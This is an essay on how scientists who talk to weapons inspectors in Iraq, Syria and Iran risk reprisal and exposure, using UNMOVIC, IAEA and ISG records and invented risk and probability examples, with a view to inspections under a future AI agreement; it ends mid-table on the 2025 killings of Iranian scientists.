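# Protecting Scientists Who Talk to Weapons Inspectors, and What AI Researchers Would Need

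## How scientists become witnesses for inspectors, and who might harm them

When states ban a weapon, they often set up an inspectorate to check whether each state complies. Inspectors visit sites, take samples, read documents and question the scientists and engineers who did the work. Questioning under a treaty or a United Nations Security Council mandate is an inspection interview. Most of the people inspectors want to question live under the government whose conduct is in doubt. That government, the home state, may pay their salaries and know where their families live, so a frank answer can do them serious harm. An international agreement on AI would raise the same difficulty if its inspectors had to ask researchers which models they had trained and how.

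### The inspectorates

Much of inspectors' experience interviewing scientists comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 led to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was set up to inspect Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to oversee their destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects nuclear sites around the world under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, was responsible for nuclear inspections in Iraq. An exchange of letters between the UN and Iraq in May 1991 gave inspectors the right to conduct interviews, according to *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

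That successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), dates from December 1999, a year after UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq on the eve of US and British air strikes. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter the country until November 2002. Squassoni's report for the US Congress, *Iraq* (2003), counts about 750 inspections by UNMOVIC and the IAEA before the invasion of March 2003. The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in June 2007 (United Nations, 2007). After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), a US-led team rather than a treaty inspectorate, searched Iraq for banned weapons and questioned many of the same scientists.

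The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has applied the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and its largest open case is Syria. The OPCW has less power to question people than the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors may interview any of a facility's staff, but only in the presence of the inspected state's representatives. The representatives may object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the team submits the question to the state in writing, and the state replies.

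A minder is an official who sits in on an interview or accompanies inspectors. In a private interview, no official of the interviewee's government is present, and the government cannot obtain a recording. Security Council resolution 1441, of November 2002, let UNMOVIC and the IAEA decide how and where to hold interviews for the Iraq inspections, including in private or abroad. The Council imposed these exceptional terms on a defeated state under threat of war. By contrast, the chemical weapons treaty, which states agreed to freely, gives inspectors the right to interview a scientist with an official of the scientist's government present.

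### Why inspectors question people

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that inspectors in Iraq found documents easy to destroy, hide, withhold and forge, and concludes that documents alone were unlikely to uncover a concealed programme. In January 2003 inspectors found some 3,000 pages in a scientist's home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that month that if Iraq had no more documents, it should at least find engineers, scientists and managers to testify. Iraq had supplied about 400 names, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts* (2003), while UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500 people in the same programmes.

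Even experts may not be able to understand a genuine document on its own. In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors had a single design for an Iraqi centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and some of the world's best centrifuge specialists could not make its details fit together. Iraq took two years to produce the engineer who knew the answer, and he explained it in five minutes. Former participants tell the story in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from a US national laboratory. Interviews also helped correct Iraqi progress reports, which had exaggerated the teams' achievements. Only the people who had done the work could help inspectors distinguish real failure from concealment. Inspectors had also wondered for a long time why two teams with related tasks had never worked together, until they sat both down at one table and saw that the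 two groups hated each other.

Testimony works best in combination with other evidence. UNMOVIC describes what each method added in the case of VX, a nerve agent that Iraq had played down. Purchase records showed large imports of ingredients. Interviews with scientists and technicians helped inspectors find gaps in Iraq's declarations, defectors added information about putting the agent into weapons, and chemical samples contained traces of its breakdown products. Some facts came out very late, as when Iraqi scientists admitted to the ISG in 2004 that they had destroyed bulk biological agent at a place Iraq had never declared.

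Inspectors are now using this method in Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in December 2024, had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others. Since March 2025 its teams have visited more than 20 of them, taken 19 samples and held several rounds of interviews with former chemical weapons experts. Together with documents, this evidence points to at least four sites that Syria may have had a duty to declare, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By August 2026 inspectors had also verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

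Interviews can also mislead inspectors. Iraq at first sent briefed spokesmen who did not understand the subject, and both sides then spent time resolving the inconsistencies their mistakes created. UNMOVIC found that inspectors who compared notes after an interview had often understood the same answers very differently, and that a second translator often read a document differently from the first. So an inspectorate needs both access to the right person and that person's candour, meaning that they tell what they know, including what their home state would rather hide.

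### Interviewees, whistleblowers and defectors

Inspectors choose whom to interview, and the person they choose may not want to meet them. In the early 1990s Iraq assigned one official to answer the IAEA's questions about centrifuges. PNNL's speakers remember him as a decent man who began to sweat whenever he started on the official line, and they teased him by telling him to put his notes away. Someone in his position cannot keep the meeting secret from his government, because the government usually arranged it. He can hide only what he said, and only if there is no minder in the room.

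A whistleblower reports a violation on their own initiative. The Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, describes a network of confidential sources in Syria between 2018 and 2024, including officers and scientists who passed on details of the chemical weapons programme at great personal risk. Those who came forward unasked were whistleblowers, though the Forum may have recruited others. Their safety depended on the government not knowing that anyone had talked. Once a government suspects a leak, a source's safety depends on the anonymity set, the group of people who could have been the source, which has only three members if three people knew the leaked fact.

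Defectors leave their home state and give its secrets to another state. They do not hide that they have talked, and they rely on distance for protection. Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan in 1995 and also spoke to UN inspectors there. Squassoni calls the result an intelligence windfall. Iraq then admitted that it had concealed parts of its programmes, and its declarations became far more detailed. The regime later lured Kamel back to Iraq, where he was killed. Distance had protected him only while he stayed abroad, and it does not protect relatives who remain at home.

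### Who might do the harm, and why

The home state has the most ways to hurt a scientist, since it controls the police, the courts and often the scientist's job. UNMOVIC notes that inspectors in Iraq had to phrase questions carefully because an interviewee who made a mistake or embarrassed the regime might suffer for it. A government can also pressure witnesses before they testify. After a chemical attack killed 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, security services questioned medical staff who had appeared in a video of the victims. After Assad fell, some of those medics told AFP (2024) that the authorities had coerced them into false testimony.

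A new government does not necessarily make it safe for scientists to speak candidly to inspectors. By May 2026 Syria's transitional authorities had detained 18 suspects over Assad's chemical weapons programme, including technical officials, Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters. The OPCW arranges its work in Syria through these same authorities. Their ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, defends prosecution as a way to prevent a repetition, in Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). The OPCW also passes information about who used chemical weapons to a UN body that helps prosecutors. All of this may be just, but an expert who explains to inspectors how the programme filled its bombs may also be giving evidence against himself.

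Foreign states may attack scientists to destroy a weapons programme. The United States attacked the Islamic State's chemical weapons specialists for this purpose, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rare interview with captured scientist raises alarm* describes how those attacks, together with strikes on facilities, decimated the group's programme. The best-known victims of such attacks are Iran's nuclear scientists.

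Loyalists of a fallen regime may punish a scientist for helping the new rulers, while an armed group may use threats to get the scientist's skills. When UNMOVIC closed, its acting head, Demetrius Perricos, pointed out that scientists and technicians with weapons expertise remained in Iraq and that non-state groups might seek toxic agents there (Arms Control Today, 2007).

An employer can dismiss a scientist, end a project or warn other employers against hiring them, all without a government order. In Iraq the distinction between employer and government hardly mattered, because the weapons programmes belonged to the state. It matters a great deal where private companies do the work, because scientists could lose their livelihoods even if the government promised them immunity and kept its promise.

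These sources of harm create two separate dangers, reprisal and exposure. Reprisal is harm done to a scientist or the scientist's family because the scientist talked or is thought to have talked. Exposure is the danger that comes from being identified as someone with important knowledge, whether or not that person talked. A warehouse clerk who tells inspectors that lorries came at night risks reprisal, but no foreign intelligence service would kill the clerk for knowing that. The Islamic State's chemists faced exposure instead. The United States attacked them for their work, and not talking to inspectors didn't protect them.

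A measure against one danger can leave the other untouched or make it worse. A private interview keeps the home state from hearing the answers, which lowers the risk of reprisal, but anyone watching the building can see that the inspectors consider this person worth interviewing. Lists of names carry the same risk, even if everyone on them stays silent. Iraq complained in the 1990s that UNSCOM was gathering intelligence that others might use for hostile purposes, and UNMOVIC concedes that UNSCOM's reliance on a few governments created a strong impression that it was not independent. UNMOVIC later adopted a rule that intelligence could flow only from governments to the inspectorate.

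### When a scientist speaks candidly

A simple rule helps to compare the protections that inspectors and governments might offer. A scientist speaks candidly when

B > p × H + C

B is what the scientist gains by speaking, or avoids by not lying. H is the harm to the scientist and their family if someone traces the disclosure to the scientist, and p is the chance of that happening. C is the damage to the scientist's career whether or not anyone traces the disclosure, for instance because it shuts down the scientist's own field.

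Suppose, with invented numbers on an arbitrary scale, that B is 10, H is 100, C is 5 and the chance of discovery is one in five. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 100 + 5 = 25, so the scientist keeps quiet. The table changes one or two terms at a time.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | p | H | C | p × H + C | With B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 25 | Silent |
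| Confidentiality holds well | 0.04 | 100 | 5 | 9 | Speaks |
| Family relocates, and nobody learns why | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 9 | Speaks |
| Family relocates, and the move gives the scientist away | 1 | 20 | 5 | 25 | Silent |
| Guaranteed employment only | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 20 | Silent |

Confidentiality lowers p, the chance of discovery. Rearranging the rule gives the highest p the scientist will accept, (B − C) / H, which here is 5 in 100. Doubling the threatened harm halves this limit, so secrecy has to be closest to perfect in the harshest states. If a minder is in the room, p is 1, and inspectors can't lower it by promising confidentiality.

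Relocation lowers H only if it covers the people whom the home state could punish instead. In PNNL's series, one of the IAEA's interviewers in Iraq recalls doubting that interviews abroad would free anyone to talk, because the scientists would have left their families behind. Leaving can also raise p to 1, since a government will guess why a scientist has left with the whole family. An employment guarantee lowers C. In the example it fails on its own, because the fear of reprisal outweighs B even with no damage to the scientist's career. It could be enough where the state is milder and the employer is the main threat.

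Under the rule, the danger of exposure counts only to the extent that speaking adds to it. If a foreign service already has the scientist's name, that danger is the same whether the scientist speaks or stays silent. Protection against exposure may therefore do little to make scientists more candid in interviews, but may still determine whether they let inspectors learn their names at all.

The calculation leaves out some motives. Scientists may believe in the programme, or think it wrong to give their country's secrets to foreigners, and then lowering p or H will not persuade them to talk. Others may talk out of conscience even when the risk is high enough that, under the rule, they would stay silent. The IAEA interviewer never told an Iraqi "you're lying", because in his view the person opposite was on duty. He also recalled a man who did not want to meet him. Iraqi officials, who on this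 occasion were eager to help, apologised repeatedly for the refusal, and when the two finally met, the man berated him throughout. The interviewer was convinced that the anger was genuine and not a way of hiding something.

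## Punishment for talking: Iraqi scientists before and after the 2003 war

### Minders, and the death of a defector

In the 1990s Iraqi officials controlled whom UNSCOM's inspectors talked to and listened in on the conversations. David Kay, who inspected Iraqi nuclear sites after the Gulf War and later led the ISG, described these conditions in a US television interview, Frontline's *David Kay*. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors sometimes announced an interview in advance so that the right people would be there, but this also gave officials time to prepare those people. Even with notice, Iraq did not always produce the people the inspectors had asked for.

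The interviews were still worth holding. In January 2003 John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, advised the prime minister's office that UNSCOM had found interviews extremely important despite Iraq's many subterfuges. He said this was especially true for biological weapons, where UNSCOM had little else to go on, according to the report of the Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the war. Blix told reporters that month that interviews with minders present were "not useless", though interviewees had faced intimidation in the past, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Two scientists who recite an official story in front of a minder can still contradict each other, and inspectors can then ask about the contradiction.

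The best-known punishment of the decade was that of the defector Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. He and other senior Iraqis had told UN inspectors, among other things, that inspections had deterred Iraq from resuming banned work. In February 1996 he accepted a pardon and returned to Iraq, where members of his own clan killed him within days.

Kamel's death is imperfect evidence of the risk to an ordinary scientist. He had broken publicly with the president and taken one of the president's daughters abroad, so the regime had several reasons to want him dead. A chemist who gave one frank answer in Baghdad would have done far less to provoke it. But any scientist who received an official assurance in 2003 could remember that a pardon had not saved a member of the ruling family.

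### Private interviews from January to March 2003

When inspectors returned in November 2002, resolution 1441 entitled them to see scientists alone, but they first needed names. In December, UNMOVIC asked Iraq to name everyone who had worked on certain parts of the banned programmes. Iraq's list omitted people it had named in earlier declarations, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The IAEA obtained a fuller list of 430 key technical staff and their current workplaces, according to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). Britain supplied a database of about 6,000 names, so the inspectors did not depend entirely on Iraq's choice. Still, a government that compiles such a list knows whom inspectors are likely to interview.

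At first, Iraqi scientists would not meet inspectors alone. By mid-January the IAEA had held two formal interviews and UNMOVIC none, and both of the IAEA's interviewees had asked for Iraqi officials to be present. On 20 January, after talks in Baghdad, the Iraqi government promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Three days later General Hossam Mohammed Amin, its chief liaison with the inspectors, said the government had done its best to push half a dozen scientists to accept, but all had refused, according to Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* (2003). The Washington Post's *UN Team Still Unable to Meet Scientists Alone* (2003) reported that the leaders of the inspections suspected Iraq of dissuading the scientists while claiming to encourage them.

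One refusal shows how little a scientist could keep from the government. On 25 January an IAEA team flew by helicopter, with Iraqi officials on board, to a site in northern Iraq to interview one man in private. He declined to talk alone, and the inspectors questioned him with an official present, according to a joint press statement from UNMOVIC and the IAEA (2003). The Iraqi foreign ministry then announced that the meeting had lasted two hours and 40 minutes and that the expert had answered every question, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Two days later another man came to his appointment at a hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on keeping a witness.

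By 28 January UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and held none, according to a further joint statement from UNMOVIC and the IAEA (2003). UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*, which relied on the same UN spokesman, gave the number asked as 13 but also reported that no private interview had taken place.

The first change came in early February. Just before Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, were due back in Baghdad on 8 February, Iraq told UNMOVIC that three people who had previously declined had changed their minds. UNMOVIC interviewed three people in private and without a tape recorder on 6 and 7 February, its spokesman told Reuters. A senior scientist talked for about four hours and a missile expert for about two and a half, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews*. The three changed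 their minds at the same time, just before high-level talks, and the news came through the government, which suggests that the government had a large part in the decision.

After that, interviewees who had stopped asking for a witness began asking to record their interviews. On 12 February a senior biologist kept his appointment with UNMOVIC but turned down its terms, while the IAEA interviewed a scientist from the old centrifuge programme, according to UN News' *UN inspectors continue efforts to interview Iraqi scientists* (2003). The IAEA let interviewees record the conversation, but UNMOVIC would not go ahead if they insisted on it. An interview is not private if the interviewee keeps the tape, and according to the IAEA, ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that interviewees had at first insisted on this too.

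A scientist with nothing to disclose could still have had good reason to want a recording. If the security services suspected him of giving something away in a private meeting, he could not prove what he had not said without a tape or a witness.

Acceptances of private interviews rose sharply in the last weeks before the war. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people and 10 had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. Iraq now seemed to be encouraging people to do without both the minder and the tape. On 11 March a chemical researcher still insisted on a recording. His was the fifth interview since 28 February to fail because the interviewee set a condition, while nine had taken place, according to a joint statement from UNMOVIC and the IAEA (2003). UNMOVIC ultimately held 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested, according to the Arms Control Association's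 *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, a summary based on UNMOVIC's May 2003 report.

| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked | Private, untaped interviews held |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| When inspections ended in mid-March | 54 | 14 |

The interview counts are consistent. Three in early February and seven in the first week of March make ten, and the statement of 11 March implies a total of twelve, two short of the final 14. UNMOVIC held only three private interviews from its first 28 requests, then made 26 more requests and held 11 more interviews. Pressure on the government had grown as a US-led army gathered on Iraq's borders, while any weapons Iraq had cannot have changed enough in a few weeks to explain the difference.

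The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose. At first they refused to come without an observer, then they came alone but asked for the interviews to be taped, and in the end two talked in private with no recording. The agency said most of the interviews helped significantly, even though so few were private. Interviews with centrifuge experts, together with Iraq's staff list, helped the IAEA work out that less than a third of the group that had developed centrifuges from 1987 to 1991 still worked at its successor company. This was evidence against a revived nuclear programme, and the agency found no sign of one. Taped interviews can therefore support a correct conclusion, at least where inspectors can check the answers against sites, documents and purchases. UNMOVIC insisted on better conditions and, as a result, did not get to interview most of the people it asked for.

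Even the private interviews did not fully convince Blix. In March 2003 he told the Security Council that undue influence was hard to exclude anywhere inside Iraq and that he intended to request interviews abroad. In his last briefing, in June, he warned that the totalitarian regime had cast doubt on the credibility of all interviews, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). Iraq had recently named many people who, it said, had taken part in destroying its biological and chemical weapons in 1991, but UNMOVIC ran out of time after interviewing only a handful. These witnesses might have supported Iraq's claim that the weapons were gone, so the fear the regime had created weakened evidence in its favour.

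### Two men who approached the inspectors

On the morning of 25 January 2003, two Iraqis approached the inspectors at or near the Canal Hotel, the UN headquarters in Baghdad. At about 7:50 a man walked up to the main gate holding an iron rod. UN guards overpowered him, found three knives on him and handed him over to the Iraqi authorities. About 45 minutes later, a second man stopped a convoy of inspectors as it left the hotel. When the driver of the first vehicle got out to talk to him, the man jumped into the driver's seat. The UN removed him and handed him over to the Iraqi authorities for questioning. Nobody was hurt.

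The UN's statement about the incidents gives no name, occupation or motive for either man, so neither is a known case of a scientist seeking protection. The first man's knives gave the guards an obvious reason to treat him as an attacker, but the statement mentions no weapon in the second case. The inspectorates were guests in Iraq, relied on its police for security outside their compound, and had no territory in which to shelter anyone. But a scientist thinking of approaching the inspectors unasked could see that the UN, if it did not recognise them as a witness, might hand them to the government they were trying to escape.

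### The alleged order to kill families

On 23 January Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, said in New York that Saddam Hussein had ordered that any scientist who cooperated in an interview be killed, along with their family. He cited "multiple sources" but named none, according to Al Bawaba.

The ISG had a much better opportunity to find out, because after the invasion it could question officials in custody and search what remained of the archives. Kay (2003) presented its first public findings to committees of Congress in *Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report*. The statement contains several accounts of orders to conceal. Officials preparing for the inspections were explicitly ordered not to declare a laboratory complex in a prison, and scientists told the ISG they had been instructed to hide a capability to make fuel for banned missiles. Kay also said the regime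 kept its secrets through fear and terror. The statement does not mention any order to kill scientists who talked, or their families.

Kay's findings make the threat plausible but don't confirm the order. In the Frontline interview he said that people in Iraq kept secrets because the penalty for revealing them was prison and death. Wolfowitz was speaking for a government that was arguing for war, and its intelligence about the weapons turned out to be wrong. His claim could still be true, since such a threat can be made without leaving a written record.

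Whether Saddam had given the order mattered less to the scientists than whether they believed he might punish their families. In the invented example from the previous section, a scientist who rates the harm from reprisal at 100 accepts at most a 5% chance of discovery. If the threat extends to a spouse and two children and raises the harm to 400, the limit falls to 1.25%. No inspectorate working in a hotel that the government might have bugged could promise that much secrecy. UNMOVIC's offices had coded locks, and technicians occasionally swept the rooms for listening devices, but interviewees still had to travel to an interview and go home afterwards.

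### Shootings after the invasion

The ISG began work in Iraq in June 2003, two months after the regime had fallen, but scientists who talked to it were still in danger. *Two Iraqi WMD Scientists Shot for Helping U.S*, a Reuters report by Zakaria, describes attacks on two of them. Kay told journalists that October that an unknown attacker had killed one scientist "literally hours after meeting" a member of his team, with a single shot to the back of the head outside the scientist's apartment. Another scientist, who had been vital to the ISG's understanding of the biological programme, was shot six times but survived. Kay conceded to Frontline that the killing might have been a robbery, but pointed out that robbers usually steal something and nothing was missing.

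These two cases are the best evidence of reprisal, because the ISG knew the men and Kay described what had happened to each of them. Other Iraqis told the ISG of threats and intimidation. In September 2003 attackers bombed the ISG's base in Irbil, injuring four staff, and fired mortars at its Baghdad headquarters. Gunmen also blocked the vehicle of a two-person team, who escaped by shooting through their own windscreen. Kay mentioned techniques for making it less obvious who was talking to his team but did not describe them. He also insisted that the ISG paid very few of its sources and that most had come forward because they wanted a free Iraq.

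Much larger numbers appeared the following spring. On 5 April 2004, The Washington Times (2004) reported that nine Iraqi scientists had been killed since Saddam fell a year earlier, and that the ISG had questioned all nine. Three days later, a second article in The Washington Times (2004) added that at least two had been cooperating. In *Who is Killing Iraqi Weapons Scientists?*, the commentator William Kristol repeated the count and blamed terrorists and Baathists, members of Saddam's party. He also cited closed testimony in which Kay had told members of Congress that assassins were targeting top scientists.

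There are reasons to be careful with the figure of nine. According to the April report, Kay announced in October that two cooperating scientists had been killed, but according to Reuters and Frontline, he described one man who died and another who survived. In August, The Washington Times (2004) counted at least four scientists killed by hostile fire after talking to the ISG, and mentioned nine only as a number from press reports. It named only one of the nine, Majid Hussein Ali, a prominent nuclear scientist who was shot twice in the back in February 2004.

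The fact that the ISG had questioned all of them is also weaker evidence than it seems. The ISG was looking for everyone who had played an important part in the weapons programmes, and by March 2004 it had met hundreds of scientists. Many of the prominent weapons scientists who died that year, for whatever reason, would have been among them. None of the reports compares the death rate of scientists the ISG questioned with that of similar scientists it did not question, which would be necessary to show that talking to the ISG was dangerous.

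Violence was widespread in Iraq, and gunmen also killed academics who had never worked on weapons and officials of the new government. In June 2004 gunmen shot and killed Bassam Salih Kubba, a deputy foreign minister and career diplomat, according to The Washington Post's *Top diplomat is killed while on his way to work*. A weapons scientist might have been killed because he had helped the Americans, because he had served Saddam or because of a private quarrel. Someone might even have killed a nuclear scientist such as Ali to eliminate his knowledge, which would make his death a case of exposure rather than reprisal. On present evidence, one killing was probably a reprisal and one attempted killing may have been. The remaining deaths do not establish a pattern.

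The scientists' fear was nonetheless real, and it outlasted the regime. Kay had hoped that the pressure on them would ease once US forces captured Saddam, which they did in December 2003. But at the end of March 2004, Kay's successor, Charles Duelfer, told senators that many Iraqi managers and scientists still saw "a grave risk" in speaking to the ISG. According to the second Washington Times article, he mentioned their fear of former regime supporters. Duelfer also said that the ISG had not yet identified the most critical people in any of the programmes, and that many of those it had found were not giving complete answers.

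### Detention by the coalition

Some scientists also had reason to fear the investigators. The US-led coalition detained senior figures from the weapons programmes and questioned them in custody. Amer al-Saadi, a chemist and engineer who had publicly represented the government in its dealings with the inspectors, surrendered to US forces in April 2003 and was still in detention six months later. The BBC journalist who interviewed Kay for Frontline told Kay that al-Saadi's family considered the detention political and believed al-Saadi knew nothing.

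Kay disagreed. Al-Saadi had run Iraq's missile programme in the 1980s and had worked for a time on chemical weapons, so he could help explain the history of both even if no weapons remained. That was a reason to question him, but hardly to hold him for months. If interrogators are convinced that weapons exist, a prisoner who truthfully says there are none will seem uncooperative to them and have nothing else to offer in exchange for release.

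Cooperation did not necessarily bring release either. Kay's statement to Congress cites a "cooperating senior detainee" on how Saddam judged the missile designers' proposals, and elsewhere draws on both detainees and cooperative sources for what the ISG had learned about long-range missiles. Such cases gave scientists still in hiding little reason to come forward, since they might help the ISG and remain in detention.

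Scientists also risked prosecution. Rihab Taha, who had worked on Iraq's biological weapons, would not answer questions about a batch of bacterial samples that a colleague said she had asked him to hide. Kay thought she knew she might face a major war crimes trial in a new Iraq. In his statement, he also said that progress on whether Iraq had tested chemical and biological substances on people was slow because Iraqis who knew about it were worried about prosecution for crimes against humanity. Protection from Saddam's loyalists would not have addressed this worry. Only an assurance about how courts would use their testimony could have, and many victims would have objected to such an assurance for crimes that grave.

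The ISG tried to get around the silence of senior officials by finding lower-ranking witnesses. It then told a senior detainee what the documents showed and what three colleagues had said about him. This is a standard way to break down a denial, but it can endanger the colleagues, because the detainee may guess who talked and later tell someone outside.

In the spring of 2004 the coalition detained a chemical weapons scientist, whom US officials did not name, and the ISG had him held at Abu Ghraib prison for further questioning. He was uncooperative at first but later seemed ready to provide valuable information. Before he could, insurgents fired mortars into the prison and killed him. A US intelligence official told The Washington Times that it was probably a lucky shot, since the insurgents had a poor record with mortars. Another defence source suspected that they had aimed at him, because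 they were receiving information about who was in the prison and where.

Nobody has shown that the attack was a reprisal, but there is clearer evidence that the coalition failed to protect a potential witness. The ISG had held him at Abu Ghraib, where an Army investigation found that detainees had no bunkers or covered shelters against mortar or rocket fire from outside.

### What a refusal proves

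A scientist's refusal to talk is evidence of a weapons programme only to the extent that scientists refuse more often when there is a programme than when there is none. If fear makes nearly everyone refuse in both cases, a refusal carries almost no information. Before the war, many people concluded from the Iraqi scientists' refusals that Iraq must be hiding something.

In an invented example, an analyst starts out thinking a state is equally likely to have a secret programme or not. If it has one, 95 out of 100 scientists refuse a private interview. If it has none, 90 out of 100 still refuse, because the government punishes anyone it suspects. After one refusal, the analyst should raise the estimated probability of a programme only from 50% to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%.

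Suppose the inspectorate offers protection that works. Scientists with nothing to reveal have little reason to refuse, and only 10 out of 100 do. In the state with a programme, 60 out of 100 still refuse, out of loyalty or because they would incriminate themselves. A refusal now raises the probability that the state has a programme to 60/70, or about 86%.

| All numbers invented | Refuse if there is a programme | Refuse if there is none | Chance of a programme after a refusal | Chance of a programme after an acceptance |
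|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Effective protection | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

An acceptance is reassuring in both rows, but rare without protection. Protection therefore lets inspectors hear from more witnesses and learn something from those who still stay away.

Many refusals are much stronger evidence than one only if the scientists decided independently. If 16 scientists did so, the small difference between 95% and 90% would compound, and their refusals would raise the probability from 50% to about 70%. But the 16 people whom UNMOVIC had asked by 28 January lived under one government and feared the same police. If a single instruction or shared fear produced all their refusals, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one, and the probability stays near 51%.

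Later findings in Iraq allow a check on one of the invented rates. The ISG found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and Time's *U.S. weapons inspector David Kay testifies before the Senate* recounts that Kay told a Senate committee in January 2004 "we were all wrong". The scientists' behaviour in early 2003 therefore shows how people may respond in a frightening state without the stockpiles inspectors are looking for. At first, all 16 requests for private interviews failed. Over the whole period, 40 of UNMOVIC's 54 requests failed, or 74%, although some of those interviews might have taken place if the inspectors had stayed longer. If 74% replaces 90% in the table and the other rate stays at 95%, a refusal raises the probability only to about 56%.

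Wolfowitz's claim also weakens the inference. If Saddam had threatened to kill every scientist who cooperated, along with their families, then even scientists with nothing to reveal had an excellent reason to refuse interviews. A government that believed he had made this threat could not consistently treat refusals as strong evidence of hidden weapons.

The suspicion had some basis, however, because Iraq did hide things from UNMOVIC. The ISG reported undeclared laboratories run by the intelligence service, and work to convert anti-aircraft missiles into ballistic missiles with a range of about 250 kilometres that apparently went on while inspectors were in the country. Kay told Frontline that two scientists who came forward after the invasion had met UN inspectors before it and withheld what they knew. What scientists hid was much smaller than the arsenals Western governments had described,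 but inspectors could not tell from a refusal which of the two they were dealing with.

Steve Buyer, a Republican congressman, drew the same inference from the murders of Iraqi scientists after the war. In April 2004 he argued that "pure logic" showed they had been selectively assassinated to stop them from talking, and that this was further evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. But loyalists who regarded any help to the Americans as treason had a motive to kill scientists whether or not any weapons remained, so the murders, like the refusals, would look much the same in either case.

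Defenders of a tougher line have a good reply, which is that Iraq was responsible for the refusals whatever an individual scientist's reasons. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to cooperate immediately, unconditionally and actively, and The Washington Post reported that the inspectors regarded the lack of private interviews as "a clear sign of noncooperation". On this view, the state had created the fear and could not use it as an excuse for failing to deliver witnesses. The timing supports this reply, since scientists changed their minds just before an important meeting and again in large numbers as war approached. Iraq evidently had more influence over their answers than General Amin had admitted.

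But Iraq could not remove its scientists' fear at will. When a dictatorship encourages people to talk freely, they may wonder whether the invitation is sincere or a test of loyalty, and a scientist who remembered Hussein Kamel's pardon would have been slow to trust it. Beyond encouraging them, Iraq could have offered private interviews from the first day, let families leave the country and stopped its officials from travelling with the interviewees. Its failure to take such steps was a breach for which the Security Council could hold it responsible.

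The Council could reasonably have penalised Iraq for breaching its duty to cooperate by keeping witnesses from the inspectors, while treating the existence of hidden weapons as a separate question, because the refusals gave almost no evidence either way. Blix made a similar distinction in June 2003, when he told the Council that it was not justified to conclude that something existed just because it was unaccounted for.

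## Danger from being identified: the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

Iraqi scientists mainly feared what their own government, or its former loyalists, would do to them for talking. Iranian nuclear scientists also have to fear foreign governments. Since 2010, attackers have killed a series of these scientists to deprive Iran of the people who could build a nuclear weapon. Most of the killings are attributed to Israel. The attackers chose their targets for their work, not for talking to inspectors. At least two were killed even though Iran had refused to let the IAEA question them.

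### Killings between 2010 and 2020

The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran ran an organised nuclear weapons programme, the Amad Plan, until 2003. Iran denies this. The physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led the plan and later headed the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Persian initials), which Western governments regard as the plan's successor.

In January 2010 a bomb killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physicist who had helped lead the Amad Plan. That November attackers killed his colleague Majid Shahriari and wounded Fereydoon Abbasi, who later ran Iran's civilian nuclear agency, on the same day. Gunmen shot the engineer Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011. In January 2012 a bomb on a car killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan and his driver. Iran described Ahmadi Roshan as a supervisor at its Natanz enrichment plant and blamed Israel and the United States, according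 to The Iran Primer's *Timeline*. Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush near Tehran in November 2020.

*Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six killings before 2025, one more than these five. The study is by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that tracks Iran's nuclear work. Iran also accused Israel of poisoning two scientists in 2022, but the circumstances remain unclear, according to ABC News' *Hamas leader's assassination sheds light on a long history*. Israel did not openly claim responsibility for these earlier attacks.

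### The war of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day air war against Iran, and this time it announced the killings itself. The Israeli military (IDF 2025) named nine senior scientists and experts killed in the opening strikes, among them Abbasi and Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist and university president. It later added two more names, and other counts are higher.

| Who gives the number | Scientists killed in June 2025 | Basis |
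|---|---|---|
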